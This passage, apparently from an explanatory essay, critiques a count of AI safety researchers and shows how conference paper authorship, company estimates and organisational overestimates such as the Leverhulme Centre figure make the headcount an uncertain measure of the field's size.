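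The same commenter pointed out that many academics work on safety without belonging to a group that uses the label, and that many Chinese groups were missing. The post listed organisations found with Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, and estimated staff numbers from their websites. Such a search is unlikely to find a professor who spends a third of their time on alignment.

Conference papers suggest that the headcount misses many people. Two conferences accepted 999 safety papers in 2026. The arXiv papers in Maganur and Kejriwal's data averaged about 5.5 authors in 2025, and at that rate the 999 papers would have about 5,500 author places. If only 600 people filled those places, each would appear on an average of about nine papers. Most of that year's papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* also have no link to a listed safety organisation or funder. The headcount therefore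 mainly describes dedicated safety organisations and is a poor estimate of how many people write safety papers.

Company figures are uncertain too. The post lists 40 full-time equivalents on technical safety at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, for a total of 90. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggests that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". This estimate is very rough, but a large airliner holds several hundred people, well above 90. Companies also employ people who split their time between safety and making models more useful, and outsiders have no good way to count them.

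Some figures are probably too high. The non-technical list gives 25 full-time equivalents for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. One of the centre's staff commented that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of transformative AI, and the list's author agreed that the estimate could be reduced.

Even if headcounts were perfect, shares based on them would differ from shares based on publications, because some jobs produce fewer papers than others. AISI has 50 full-time equivalents on the technical list, more than any other organisation. If its staff spend much of their time testing models for the government, and some of the results stay confidential, AISI could employ a large share of the field's researchers but publish a small share of the field's papers.
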